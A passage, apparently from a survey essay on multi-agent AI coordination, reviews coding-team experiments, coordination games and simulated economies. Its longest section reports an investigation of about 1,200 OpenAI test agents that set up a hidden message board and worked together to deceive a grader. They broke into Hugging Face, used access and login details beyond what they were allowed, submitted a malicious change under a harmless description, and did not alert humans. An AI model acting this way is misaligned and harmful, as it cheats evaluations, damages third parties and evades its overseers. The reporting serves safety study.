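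Keeping to one's own files is a reasonable strategy, similar to how human programmers divide large projects into modules. But the modules still have to fit together, and neither of Anthropic's metrics measures whether they did. The games were bad whichever model built them, because they did not run at human speed and their interfaces were inscrutable. A high merge rate is evidence of orderly work but a poor guide to the product's quality.

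Anthropic tried three prompts for organising the groups. The first told the agents to form teams, the second specified the teams (such as programming, art direction and play-testing), and the third made one agent the "CEO" and told the rest to take assignments from it. The choice of prompt made little difference. Results from a single task cannot settle whether agents need a hierarchy, but other studies of flat and hierarchical teams address that question directly.

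### Why changes that work alone fail together

The game experiment varied the model and group size, but every group faced an interdependent task. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of interdependence with pairs of programming tasks. One agent could do both tasks in a pair, or two agents could do one each.

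A pair of tasks is called contradictory when both change the same code. One task might be to make a sort ignore capitalization, and the other to add an option for descending order. The two agents then replace the same line with different versions. Each version works on its own, but neither does both jobs, even though a line that does both is easy to write. A pair is called complementary when the tasks meet at an interface. For example, one agent writes a function that returns a list, while the other agent's code expects a dictionary. The two changes merge without warning and then fail when the program runs.

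Mediratta and colleagues built 155 such pairs, all of which have a joint solution. These are the results for Claude Opus 4.8 on 85 of them, with token costs relative to one agent doing both tasks:

| How the agents worked | Contradictory pairs solved | Cost | Complementary pairs solved | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with both tasks | 62% | 1.00 | 86% | 1.00 |
| Two agents, one after the other | 54% | 1.18 | 77% | 1.12 |
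| Two at once, unaware of each other | 16% | 1.17 | 57% | 1.14 |
| Two at once, aware of each other | 26% | 1.14 | 60% | 1.21 |
| Two at once, able to send messages | 20% | 1.42 | 63% | 1.43 |
| The same, and each also sees the other's task | 56% | 2.74 | 83% | 1.31 |

Six combinations of open-weight models and coding tools showed the same large drop in performance when agents worked at the same time. Task difficulty alone can't explain the drop, because the tasks were the same throughout. When a single agent given both tasks failed, it had usually written code that did not meet the requirements. When two agents failed on a pair of contradictory tasks, each had met its own requirements in 58% of cases, but their code could not be combined.

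The agents did well once they could see each other's tasks. They could also have asked each other about their tasks, but messages helped much less than one might expect. The agents often wrote about the right subject, but they read messages too late or not at all, or agreed on a design and then failed to carry it out. Sometimes each agent left the merging to the other.

Taking turns recovers most of the loss with almost no extra overhead, because the second agent can see what the first one did. But giving the second agent the history of earlier edits raised the share of handovers in which it overwrote them from 15% to 30%. The transcripts suggest that an agent with the history often judged the edits to be failed attempts at its own task, while an agent without it tended to treat the code as existing behaviour to build on. Turn-taking is also impractical for large groups, since the last of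 100 agents would have to wait for 99 others.

Conflicts increase as more agents edit the same file. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) reports scripted tests in which n agents rewrote one file at the same time and caused n − 1 conflicts, so 32 agents caused 31. A system that detected conflicts and warned the agents did not help, because the warnings came after the edits. Scheduling the edits in advance eliminated the conflicts. No conflicts occurred when the agents worked on unrelated tasks.

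Agents can share the tools on a machine as well as code. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026) describes a subagent that replaced the machine's copy of Git, a program for tracking changes to code. Later checks in the same run used the altered copy without any sign that something was wrong.

These failure rates don't apply to ordinary programming, because the researchers chose tasks that were certain to interact. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (2026) reports that in tasks built around 12 functions from Django, a popular web framework, 97% of the paired changes interfered with each other. An ideal message about the other change fixed 82% of the failures. Such unresolved clashes were rare in the reviewed history of real projects, but reviewers may catch them before they enter the record, so it is still unclear how often agents create them.

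### What coordination costs

Even when a group succeeds, it uses more computation. According to Anthropic's guide to building multi-agent systems, groups typically use 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent on an equivalent task. Each agent needs its own copy of the background information, and the agents have to write and read messages and summarise results at every handover.

The way work is divided among agents affects how many tokens they use. Human organisations often divide work by profession, and Anthropic tried this in one test, with separate agents as planner, programmer, tester and reviewer. The agents spent more tokens on coordination than on the work itself, since each needed to learn what the others already knew. The guide recommends dividing work so that agents need to share little knowledge. An agent that writes a feature should also write its tests, but research on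 two separate markets can go to two agents.

Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026), in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, measured how much the extra tokens improved results. They had agents build whole programs and scored the programs with hidden tests. On randomly drawn tasks, allowing an agent to use subagents raised the share of tests passed by only 1 to 5 percentage points and cost 2.6 to 3.8 times as much. At equal cost, the single agent did at least as well, so the collaboration gain Γ was at most about 1.

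Subagents helped more on hard tasks, but part of the gain came from more thorough exploration and checking, which a single agent can also do. In one task the agents had to rebuild a database tool and could run the original for comparison. A single GPT-5.6 Sol agent stopped with a program that passed 47% of the hidden tests, and with subagents it reached 77%. Lyu and colleagues then gave a single agent a short instruction to explore the original thoroughly before starting and to check its own program against it. With that instruction, the single agent reached 75% at a fraction of the cost of using subagents. The newer GPT-6.1 Sol reached 88% alone, and subagents added only two points.

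A good part of the apparent benefit of cooperation therefore came from checking. Two other benefits seem more durable: a subagent starts with an empty conversation, while an agent that has worked for hours tends to keep making small edits to the same code, and groups wrote more modular code. On three hard tasks where the agents worked until a budget of up to 20 hours ran out, groups eventually overtook single agents at equal cost, unless their code broke. These long runs cost about $500 each for a group using GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with less than $20 for a run that ended when the agent thought it had finished.

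Better organisation can make teams of agents more efficient. In Anthropic's first attempts to write a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. Martin reports that a shared graph of unproved statements solved this problem. Each statement had its own file, which the computer could check separately, so agents seldom needed to edit the same thing. The later team of 1,000 agents used a general-purpose database instead and needed a third as many output tokens. It also had a better model and started with 47 results from the earlier proof, so the database does not explain the whole reduction.

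### Agreeing without talking

If messages use up resources and agents often misuse them, agents would benefit from making compatible choices without any. Sinishaw, Meriaux and Dudek (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?*, tested this with simulated robots on a grid. In each team of two to six, every robot had to reach a different destination, and the team aimed to have the last robot arrive as early as possible. At the start, each robot shared one ranking of the destinations with the others. If two or more robots then chose the same destination, each robot's language model had to name the robot that should get it, without knowing the others' answers.

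Suppose robot 1 is 3 steps from destination G and 5 from H, and robot 2 is 4 steps from G and 8 from H. Both prefer G. If robot 1 goes there, robot 2 has to walk to H and the team finishes in 8 steps. If robot 2 goes there, the team finishes in 5. Both models should therefore choose robot 2 for G, although robot 1 is closer.

The trials produced 8,511 conflicts, most of them between two robots. Five of the seven models agreed on the first attempt more than 90% of the time:

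| Model | Agreement on the first attempt |
|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 99.0% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 96.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 95.9% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 90.9% |
| Phi-4 14B | 90.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 70.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.6% |

The lowest agreement rate is not impressive, because two robots that answered at random would agree half the time. Robots can also agree easily by following a fixed rule, such as always letting the one with the lower number win. But the models usually agreed on a good answer. Every model's team finished sooner on average than it did under that rule, and the two Gemma teams came within about 0.6 steps of the best possible average of 13.2.

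The conditions favoured coordination. The robots had the same preferred destination but shared a single score, so they had nothing to bargain over. Every model's prompt contained the same distances and payoffs and stated that the other models were identical copies. A model that could work out the best answer could therefore predict that its copies would do the same. Agents with private information, or running on different models, would have less basis for predicting agreement.

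### When a group is more than a crowd

Making identical choices helps when agents have to name the same winner, but it can be a serious weakness in tasks that require agents with the same instructions to do different things. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2026), a paper at the ICLR machine-learning conference, used such a task to distinguish a team from agents merely running in parallel.

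Ten agents each guess a number, and the sum of their guesses has to match a hidden target. They can't see one another's guesses and don't know how many agents there are. After each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low. If the target is 55 and every agent guesses 5, the total is 50, and if they all then move up to 6, it is 60. Agents that all reason alike can go back and forth between these totals forever. To reach 55, some agents have to guess higher than others, without anyone to tell them which ones should.

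Riedl looked for coordination by measuring synergy, a term from information theory for information that several parts carry jointly and none carries alone. For example, a staircase lamp with a switch at each end may be on whenever the switches are in different positions. You can work out whether the lamp is on if you know both positions, but knowing only one doesn't help. Redundancy is when all the agents' guesses carry the same information, which here means that the agents are aligned.

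One of his tests compares how well the group and its members predict what happens next:

S = I(V now; V next) − [I(X₁ now; V next) + … + I(X₁₀ now; V next)]

V is the group's error, meaning the total minus the target, and X₁ to X₁₀ are the agents' separate guesses. I(A; B) is mutual information, or how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. S is positive if the group's current error provides more information about its next error than the sum of what each guess provides separately. S subtracts shared information once for each agent that has it, so a well-aligned group can get a negative score even if it has some synergy.

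A positive score could also arise by chance, so Riedl recalculated it after shuffling the data, either by mixing up which agent made which guess or by shifting the agents' guesses in time relative to one another. Shuffling should remove signs of real coordination between particular agents, because it scrambles the record of who guessed what, or when.

The experiment used 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents in each of three conditions. The first prompt contained only the rules, the second added a persona with a name, occupation and personality for each agent, and the third also told agents to think about what others might do. All three conditions showed synergy overall, but only the third produced groups whose behaviour was stable, in the sense that the current guesses of three agents together predicted the group's next error. Agents in this condition also settled into the most distinct roles. Some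 based their guesses on their invented lives, and one mentioned its experience of "corraling cattle".

More structure did not clearly lead to more success, since the proportion of groups that found the number did not differ significantly between the three prompts. Neither synergy nor alignment predicted success by itself, but groups that had both did better. This fits research on human teams, which finds that members need a common aim and different contributions. Riedl's result is a correlation within a single task, and when he tested whether the third prompt improved results by increasing synergy, the effect was just short of statistical significance.

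The positive result for synergy also depends on pooling hundreds of groups and correcting for bias. In one version of the test, only about 3.5% of individual groups passed the usual threshold for significance, when about 5% would pass by chance. The measure therefore isn't yet ready for deciding whether a particular set of agents is a team.

### A town whose prices barely moved

A market can coordinate people who never discuss a plan. When tourists fill a town's restaurants, owners can raise prices and offer higher wages, which gives workers a reason to move where they are needed. This works only if somebody changes the prices and wages, and Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026) found in *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* that their agents hardly ever changed them.

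Regmi and colleagues put 100 agents in a simulation of the lakeside district of Pokhara in Nepal, with 762 businesses. The agents worked, shopped and talked, and some owned businesses and could set prices and wages. The researchers compared two-week runs in which a tourist arrived every two simulated hours with runs in which six arrived every hour. The software recorded every rupee, so they could trace exactly where the money went.

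| | Few tourists | Many tourists | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tourists per hour | 0.5 | 6 | 12 |
| Business revenue (rupees) | 289,370 | 1,337,007 | 4.62 |
| Wages paid (rupees) | 260,389 | 267,459 | 1.03 |
| Menu items with a new price | 0.27% | 0.32% | |

Revenue rose because about 1.5 times as many businesses made sales and each took in about three times as much. Almost none of the extra money reached the workers, whose wages fell from 90% of revenue to 20%. The researchers also gave 5,000 rupees to 20 randomly chosen agents, who still had about 97% of it 13 simulated days later. Human households typically spend between a fifth and a half of a windfall.

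The town's agents may have had too little reason to think about prices, so the result does not show that language models cannot respond to demand. The owners used the tool for changing prices only about 18 times per run, out of some 28,000 tool calls, and Regmi and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the menus to be sticky. They did not test whether reminding owners that they could raise wages would change the result. The sellers in Anthropic's simulated market, whose job was to maximise profit, did adjust their prices to one another's.

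They also failed to learn from error messages, a much plainer signal. About 97% of their invitations to talk failed, mostly because the software limited how many conversations an agent could be in, and the error message gave this reason. In one run the message appeared 3,894 times, and the agents kept sending invitations at about the same rate. Replacing the main model, Qwen3.8-27B, with gpt-oss-20b changed every economic outcome the researchers compared but barely changed this problem.

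### What long-running agents do with their records

The research group AI Digest has watched agents work together outside a simulation for more than a year in a project called the AI Village. The project began with four agents running two hours a day and had grown to 27 agents running eight hours a day by the time Kozobarich (2026) wrote *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*. The agents have their own computers, a group chat, email and shared documents. They pursue each goal, such as opening online shops or reducing global poverty, for one to three weeks.

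The agents' main difficulty is keeping track of what they have done. After 40 actions, an agent has to decide what to add to its memory file, and when the file gets too long, the agent summarizes it and continues from the summary. Some of what it did gets left out, so it repeats work. A subtler problem is that the agent keeps its conclusions but loses its doubts about them. For example, an agent may check half of a document and write that it checked the document. A few summaries later, no record shows that it checked only half, and other agents may rely on the claim in their own work.

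The agents try to solve this problem by writing more documents, including handover notes, onboarding guides and lists of lessons learned. Kozobarich, who followed the project as an outside observer, found that the agents seldom reread them. New agents don't learn that the guides exist, and the group rediscovers lessons it has already recorded. A tool for searching the Village's history did not change this. The agents on the German wikis, by contrast, had a feed that led them directly to notes they needed immediately.

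Kozobarich compares the Village to a field site. It can reveal problems that short experiments would miss, such as a false memory that takes days to spread. But there is no second Village where the same agents have better memory or no group chat, so nobody can say which feature of the set-up causes a failure. The models and goals have also changed, which makes it hard to tell whether the agents are getting better at cooperating or are just newer models. The evidence is one observer's selection of episodes, so it gives no reliable estimate of how often these failures occur.

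## How 1,200 agents organised themselves on a message board

OpenAI meant to keep the agents it was testing in July 2026 isolated from one another, so they had no group chat or shared documents like those in the AI Village, but they found a way to leave messages. Within five days about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the break-in at Hugging Face. Although nobody had designed an organisation, by then the group had coordinators, specialists, volunteers and rules for avoiding clashes.

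The most detailed account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two of the investigators were from METR, which evaluates AI models independently of the companies that build them, and one was from the AI safety group Redwood Research. They had a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which record each agent's actions and the reasoning it wrote before acting. Unlike the researchers who studied the German wikis, they could often see which agents had read a message as well as which one had written it.

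### Why the agents looked for help

From 7 July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test. Each agent had to break into a practice program through one specified flaw, and many could work for several days. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks were impossible by mistake, because the specified flaw did not allow a break-in. OpenAI reports that no model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%). These unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

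OpenAI also found that agents with a higher reasoning effort, a setting for how much a model reasons, were more likely to use the board. The board therefore attracted persistent agents that had run out of legitimate options, a small minority of the agents in the test. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on an internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

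All the agents installed software from a shared store, where they could also leave short entries for others to see. In May, during training, one agent had left a note there asking for a missing file, and others found such notes and added their own. After a security problem, OpenAI replaced the store on 6 July, which erased the old messages. But the research model's training had overlapped with the earlier boards, and OpenAI thinks that training reinforced the habit of using such channels. The July agents were therefore probably already inclined to start a new board.

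### From one request to a busy board

On the evening of 8 July, an agent concluded that its task was impossible. It had noticed that other agents were using the same store, so it posted a short request for ideas under the name PHASEONE10841, taken from its task. Other agents soon found the request and replied in the same form. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, or about one every nine seconds. After six hours, 76 agents had posted 1,953 messages. Many more agents joined when OpenAI launched new batches on 10 and 11 July.

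The founder didn't know that it had started all this, and wrote in its reasoning that many agents had discovered messaging at the same time. Other agents in the same test had started another board about five hours earlier, but it stayed much smaller.

Agents began their messages on the new board with "zz". Their usual tool listed entries in reverse alphabetical order, so this prefix put messages at the top, above millions of unrelated entries. METR suspects that the founder got the idea from an existing entry whose name happened to begin that way. After the prefix, agents usually put a word for the type of message, such as ASK or ANSWER, then often the sender, the recipient, the time and a label to use in replying. Newcomers could learn this format by reading a few examples, as newcomers did on the wikis.

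The messages were so terse that a human would need a lot of context to follow them, but other agents often seemed to understand them immediately. METR suggests this was because the agents ran on the same or similar models and had similar tasks.

Most of the messages were ordinary conversation. In METR's rough classification, about 37,000 shared information or ideas and 19,000 asked for something. Only about 3,800 were explicitly about coordination, such as plans, claims to a piece of work and requests to wait.

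### A successor with a larger budget

About ten hours after the first request, a new agent introduced itself and asked for the founder's notes. It had the same task as the founder but a much larger budget, so it could work for much longer. The founder reasoned that the new agent could take over the research, so it posted a file of its findings and unfinished projects. The new agent thanked the founder and skipped a check that the notes listed as done.

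This handover probably worked better than the mostly unread notes in the AI Village, because the successor had asked for the founder's file and needed it right away. But the successor would have built on any mistake in the file.

The group mainly aimed to deceive the test's automatic grader into passing agents whose tasks were impossible. Many agents were already working on this when the successor arrived, and it saw a problem: "We can coordinate broad coalition, but too many duplicate efforts." It began to hand out assignments. In an early one, it listed the parts of a problem it was working on, suggested other parts for the recipient, and asked the recipient to avoid duplicating work. It eventually sent hundreds of assignments, and recipients often passed parts of them on to other agents.

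The successor resembled an orchestrator, but nobody had given it authority over the other agents, and its assignments worked only because they accepted them. METR estimates that it sent about 20% of assignments on the board on 9 July and about 5% by 11 July, as other coordinators became more active. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work that originated with it. Because the sample was small, the share among all agents could be anywhere from about a sixth to a half.

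### Specialists and volunteers

Some agents took charge of a single project. One led an effort to understand why agents' computers sometimes reset without warning, and another later built an automatic log of the resets. Agents with identical tasks formed small teams. A few agents made explicit trades, such as watching each other's files, but most helped without asking for anything in return.

A reset returned an agent's memory to an earlier state but left its messages on the board, so agents also began to keep backup notes there. The board's founder had not planned this use. One agent found messages that it did not remember sending.

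Volunteers had the most unusual role. They ran experiments that gave a result only after the volunteer had finished its task or wrecked its own set-up, so the result was useless to it but could help other agents. The successor assigned some long-running agents as recruiters, who looked for agents with little budget left and persuaded them to volunteer.

One recruit promised to run an experiment and then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent urged it to keep its word, arguing that its own chance of passing was already gone and that the result could save hundreds of others. The recruit wrote that its gut was against it, but that fairness and the total benefit favoured going ahead. It seems to have decided to do so, though METR did not confirm this.

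Some agents resisted. The agent that first proposed one type of risky experiment prepared to run it, estimated that the danger to its own task outweighed the little the group would learn, and cancelled it minutes before finishing. In another case, a volunteer announced a test and never reported back. Over the next ten minutes, the others grew worried, concluded that the damage was permanent and warned everyone not to repeat the test.

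The volunteers often gave up less than it seems. Many believed that they had already spoiled their own chances, and recruiters chose them partly for that reason. Still, METR found many agents that shared discoveries or built tools with no clear benefit to themselves, and noticed none that used the others' work without contributing anything.

### How the group changed direction

The successor's plan did not include attacking Hugging Face. On 9 July the founder had asked whether anyone had access to the company's site, which hosted data that might be useful. The next day another agent took up the request and found a way in, and early on 11 July it found a better one. A different agent reproduced the method and posted it. Within hours, hundreds of agents had abandoned other projects, and by that afternoon most activity on the board concerned the attack.

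The agents divided the attack into what they called lanes. Several agents, including the one that had made the latest breakthrough, assigned others to lanes. The successor played only a minor part. Leadership seems to have gone much more to the agents closest to the most promising discovery than to those that had led before.

At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment. METR's analysis had identified eleven agents as the main coordinators of the attack, and all of those still running were among the agents that stopped. METR thinks that some outside process ended the runs, but does not know why. Activity dropped sharply, and the attack was already winding down when Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents the next day. Many ordinary agents had stopped too, and by 13 July a different agent was coordinating much of the remaining work, so the drop in activity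 does not show that the group needed its leaders.

### The rules and the problems behind them

As more agents used the same files and tools, they began to get in one another's way. They responded with a small set of rules:

| Rule | What it meant | Problem it answered |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | One agent is responsible for a file or project | Several agents changing the same thing |
| HOLD | Others should wait | Actions that would disrupt work in progress |
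| VETO | An agent objects to an announced plan | Risky steps that affect others |
| STOP | Agents should call off an activity | Actions that turn out to be harmful |
| Personal mailbox | Messages for one agent go in its own folder | Too many messages in the main list |
| Signed message | The sender can prove that it holds a certain key | Agents posting under another agent's name |

A useful rule could catch on slowly, as happened with personal mailboxes. An agent created the first one on the evening of 9 July and announced it on the board, but nobody ever wrote to it. About five hours later, a different agent found the main list too crowded and apparently invented the mailbox again. It also asked the others to write there, and some hours later an agent with the same task did. The first clear case of copying came later on 10 July, when an agent inspected another agent's new mailbox and within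 minutes made its own, which eventually collected 124 entries. By the end of 13 July, agents had sent about 19,500 messages through mailboxes.

The practice of signing messages spread much faster. Anyone could post under any name, and on the morning of 13 July an agent admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another and set off an action by doing so. Another agent then announced that future orders to go ahead would need a digital signature. To sign messages, an agent keeps one key secret and publishes a matching one, which others can use to check that a message came from the holder of the secret key. Nineteen agents published keys within two and a half hours, and they signed 429 messages that day.

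The signatures could show that two messages had the same author, but not that the author was entitled to the name. They also helped only if someone checked them. METR found that one agent acted on a signed message and cited the signature as its authority, apparently without verifying it.

### When the rules worked and when they failed

One team kept a shared file that only its owner, agent B, was supposed to change. The file disappeared and B did not respond. Agent D had a copy and tested it, but hesitated to restore the file because that would break the single-writer rule. It weighed breaking the rule against leaving the file missing, then recalled that another agent with a similar problem had waited a while before making an emergency replacement. D followed this precedent. It announced a countdown, received no veto and restored the file. When B returned, it thanked D for taking over and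 wrote that it would hold back its own changes.

The rule let the team repair its work without fighting over who was in control. D had also looked beyond the rule's wording to its purpose and searched for a precedent.

In another case, an agent proposed a step with higher stakes and said it would go ahead unless somebody vetoed it. It waited about 40 seconds and proceeded when nobody objected. Silence is a reasonable sign of consent only if others have had time to read the proposal. Agents busy with long tasks could easily miss a message for 40 seconds, so the short wait removed the protection the rule was meant to give, even though the agent had formally followed it.

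Nothing forced agents to obey a HOLD. One agent issued a HOLD on a shared code repository, then found that another agent had changed the repository anyway, so a job it was about to start would run the wrong code. The first agent described the other as reckless or malign, and planned to reverse the change and post a VETO. In another case, an agent noticed that many others were ignoring a HOLD but decided to respect it.

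The rules could even restrain the group's misconduct. One agent considered using an account that was not its own to email a researcher and request access to private data, and it asked the board for consent. Another agent vetoed the plan because it would mean manipulating a real person, and the first agent obeyed. But agents could also read a missing prohibition as permission. One found login details for another company's service, noted that no one on the board had issued a HOLD on them, and concluded that it was free to find out what they gave access to. In such cases, agents had begun to rely on the board instead of the test's instructions to decide what they were allowed to do.

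### Why agents joined the attack

Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined, though some only briefly. METR had AI agents examine the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour and label every motive they found:

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
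| Shared tools or login details | 66 |
| Exploring an opportunity | 44 |
| An assignment or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the practice program | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

METR did not have time to check these labels in detail. If they are roughly right, agents acted more often in the hope of finding something useful than on direct orders or out of concern for peers. That hope is hard to separate from concern for peers, though, because anything an agent learned about the grader could help both itself and the others on the board.

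The agents generally did not mistake the attack for part of the test. In the transcripts METR checked for this, they often wrote that what they were doing was unintended, and some asked whether it was ethical. One gave "task impossible, peers doing it" as its reasons for continuing.

At least one agent recognised that another was probably uploading malicious data to Hugging Face, and decided to stay away. Another avoided an action that could have shut down or deleted the company's machines, but kept using access it should not have had. METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none did. Some thought reporting was not their task or saw no way to do it, and some took their concerns to the message board instead. OpenAI did not connect its agents with the break-in until 20 July.

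Anderson cautions against treating the high participation rate as evidence of very strong peer influence, because agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. The other agents' example may have given them an excuse for something they were inclined to do anyway. This would also help explain why no agent raised the alarm. A fair test would show the same messages to agents that had not gone looking for them.

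### How much the organisation achieved

METR concludes that the group reached several milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. The volunteers' experiments are the clearest example, because an agent cannot use a result that arrives after it has stopped. Cooperation also helped the attack on Hugging Face, because one agent's discovery was available to hundreds of others within hours. Anderson argues that real attacks gain more from coordination than searches for flaws in code do, because many agents can act before the defenders respond.

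The group did not find a general way past the grader during the period METR studied, and METR could not determine how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. Much of it addressed a check that OpenAI had not set up, because the agents believed the grader would examine how they had obtained their answers. One agent also used the interval between two earlier waves of resets to predict another, and persuaded others to speed up their plans, but the wave did not come when predicted. Nobody ran isolated agents with the same total budget for comparison, so the group's collaboration gain cannot be calculated.

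The investigation had other limits. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July. METR gives 26 June as the formal start, but nearly all the transcripts it reviewed date from 7 July or later. Both accounts leave out what the agents did after 13 July, when a later group found the board and adopted signed messages. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which could remove confidential details from their report. They could not run new tests on the main model because OpenAI had deactivated it.

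The records were fairly complete. METR took 100 random messages and tried to find who had written them. It traced 93 to the exact action that posted them and linked six more to a particular agent or its script, leaving one unexplained. The timing is less certain, because METR had to reconstruct when most actions took place. The estimates it could test were usually within a minute, but the worst was about nine hours off.

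A more serious problem is that METR relied heavily on analysis agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. It used them because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. The analysis agents made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were studying. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description, and the analysis agent did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis agent suggested that the first might even have overstated the concern, since the board had approved the change.

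METR warns that its analysis agents may have made the group look more impressive and better coordinated than it was. This matters most for the stories about individual agents, many of which the investigators could not fully check. The board's size and main conventions are more certain because they can be seen directly in the messages.

### Coordination across separate test runs

Later that month, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) saw agents running on another company's model make contact in a similar way. AISI's *Incident Report* describes an agent that left public messages on GitHub, a site for sharing code, offering to work with other agents on the same cybersecurity challenge. It also left instructions for reusing accounts and other material it had created, which later agents found and used. Anderson identifies the agents that coordinated across test runs as instances of Anthropic's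 Mythos 5.

This was a much smaller episode. AISI found unsanctioned actions in only 10 of 122 runs, and most of those actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off some safeguards, and it does not yet know how likely such behaviour is under other conditions. But these agents ran on a different company's model and used a different channel, so OpenAI's research model is not the only one that leaves help for unknown peers.

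## Why groups of similar agents make the same mistake

Most agents on OpenAI's message board ran on the same model, but they ended up in different roles because they had different tasks, budgets and discoveries. Agents with fewer differences often do the same thing at the same time, so many of them can make the same mistake. Discussion can help when one agent knows what the others have missed, but groups often ignore an agent that is right, and agents sometimes believe one that is wrong.

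### Eighteen branches with the same name

One agent differs from another only in its model, its context and its scaffolding, the software that connects the model to its tools. Anthropic found that when all three are similar, agents make similar choices even if they have countless options. In an early version of the game-building experiment, 30 agents started at the same time, and 18 of them created a branch (a separate line of work on the code) called "mvp-game-loop". In a writers' workshop with no guidance on what to write about, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked a swarm to build impressive things, over half of the agents built either a ray tracer, which renders images by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile itself.

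A repeated title does no harm, but the agents with similar software projects also had similar failures, although they could have warned one another. When the agents all polled the overloaded job queue at high frequency, the system accepted about one request in 20,000. The agents that defected together in the repeated prisoner's dilemma lowered their own scores.

### Room for sixty

Suppose 100 agents share a server that can handle 60 requests per round. If each agent tosses its own coin to decide whether to send a request, demand averages 50 requests and exceeds 60 in just under 2% of rounds.

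Now suppose every agent follows the same rule and asks unless the last round was overcrowded. In the first round all 100 ask and the server overloads. In the second they all hold back and the server is idle, and in the third they all ask again. Average demand is still 50, but half the rounds are overcrowded and the other half are empty.

Sharing a rule is not the problem in itself, because "toss a coin" is also a shared rule. The second rule causes trouble because it gives every agent the same answer. Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, express the difference with a standard formula for the variance of demand, which measures how widely demand swings:

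Variance = N × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

N is the number of agents and p is the probability that each one asks. The correlation ρ is 0 if the agents choose independently and 1 if they always choose alike. The square root of the variance is the standard deviation, the size of a typical deviation from the average.

| How the 100 agents choose | Average demand | Standard deviation | Overcrowded rounds |
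|---|---|---|---|
| Independently (ρ = 0) | 50 | 5 | 2% |
| With a slight correlation (ρ = 0.05) | 50 | 12 | about 19% |
| All alike (ρ = 1) | 50 | 50 | 50% |

The figure in the middle row depends on the assumption that demand still follows a bell curve. A correlation of 0.05 would be hard to notice between any two agents, but it makes overcrowding about ten times as common.

### Do more capable models crowd less?

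Mori and Johnson tested language models in a game of this kind, a version of the El Farol bar problem, in which a bar is worth visiting only if it is not too full. Groups of three or four agents repeatedly chose whether to request a resource that could serve one or two of them. They were given the capacity, the number of players and the demand in recent rounds, but could not communicate with each other.

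When four agents shared a resource with room for two, groups of larger models (GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) overloaded it in 72.5% of rounds. Smaller models from the same three companies did so in 53.8%. If each agent had tossed a coin to decide whether to request the resource, they would have overloaded it in 31.25% of rounds on average.

The coin is a demanding comparison because the scoring gave agents a reason to ask more than half the time. An agent won a point if it asked and there was room, or if it held back and the resource overloaded. Otherwise it lost a point. If the other three agents toss coins, asking wins half the time and holding back wins only one time in eight. When four self-interested agents choose independently, the equilibrium is for each to ask about 65% of the time, and the resource overloads in about 57% of rounds. The smaller models were close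 to this figure. The larger ones were well above it, but Mori and Johnson warn that the runs also differed in the agents' assigned personalities and in how the software added randomness, so model size may not be the cause.

The agents' personalities had a large effect on overload. In groups of three with room for one, cautious agents overloaded the resource in 25% of rounds, contrarians in 70%, agents told that patterns repeat in 81%, and optimists in 89%. The agents' choices in these groups were almost uncorrelated from round to round, so most of the overload probably came from a shared tendency to ask too often. Three agents that each independently ask in 80% of rounds will clash in about 90% of them. This differs from Mori and Johnson's main explanation for overload, which is that similar reasoning makes agents surge together.

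The paper also describes "tribes", meaning types of behaviour rather than factions. A statistical program sorted 154 agents from 43 separate runs into three clusters. About 48% asked in most rounds and rarely succeeded, 27% asked more moderately and succeeded more often, and 25% seldom asked. An agent's cluster depended in large part on its prompt. For example, nearly three quarters of the agents prompted to be optimists were in the first cluster.

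### The ratio of capacity to agents

*Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) describes a later experiment that varied the scarcity of the resource and gave agents a way to form factions. Seven agents competed for a resource that could serve between one and six of them. They ran on very small models, with 124 to 410 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), chosen to represent software on cars, drones or medical devices without a reliable internet connection.

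The models did not reason about the game. In each round:

1. A model reads recent demand as a string of digits, such as "3,1,2,4,", and predicts the next digit.
2. A separate program that knows the capacity uses this prediction to calculate q, the probability that there will be room.
3. The agent asks for the resource with probability dq + (1 − d)(1 − q), where d is its disposition.

An agent with d = 1 follows the forecast and one with d = 0 does the opposite. If q is 0.8, the first asks 80% of the time and the second 20%.

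Johnson compared five designs:

| Level | Design | Overload when the resource is scarce |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Independent coin tosses, weighted to match capacity | Lowest |
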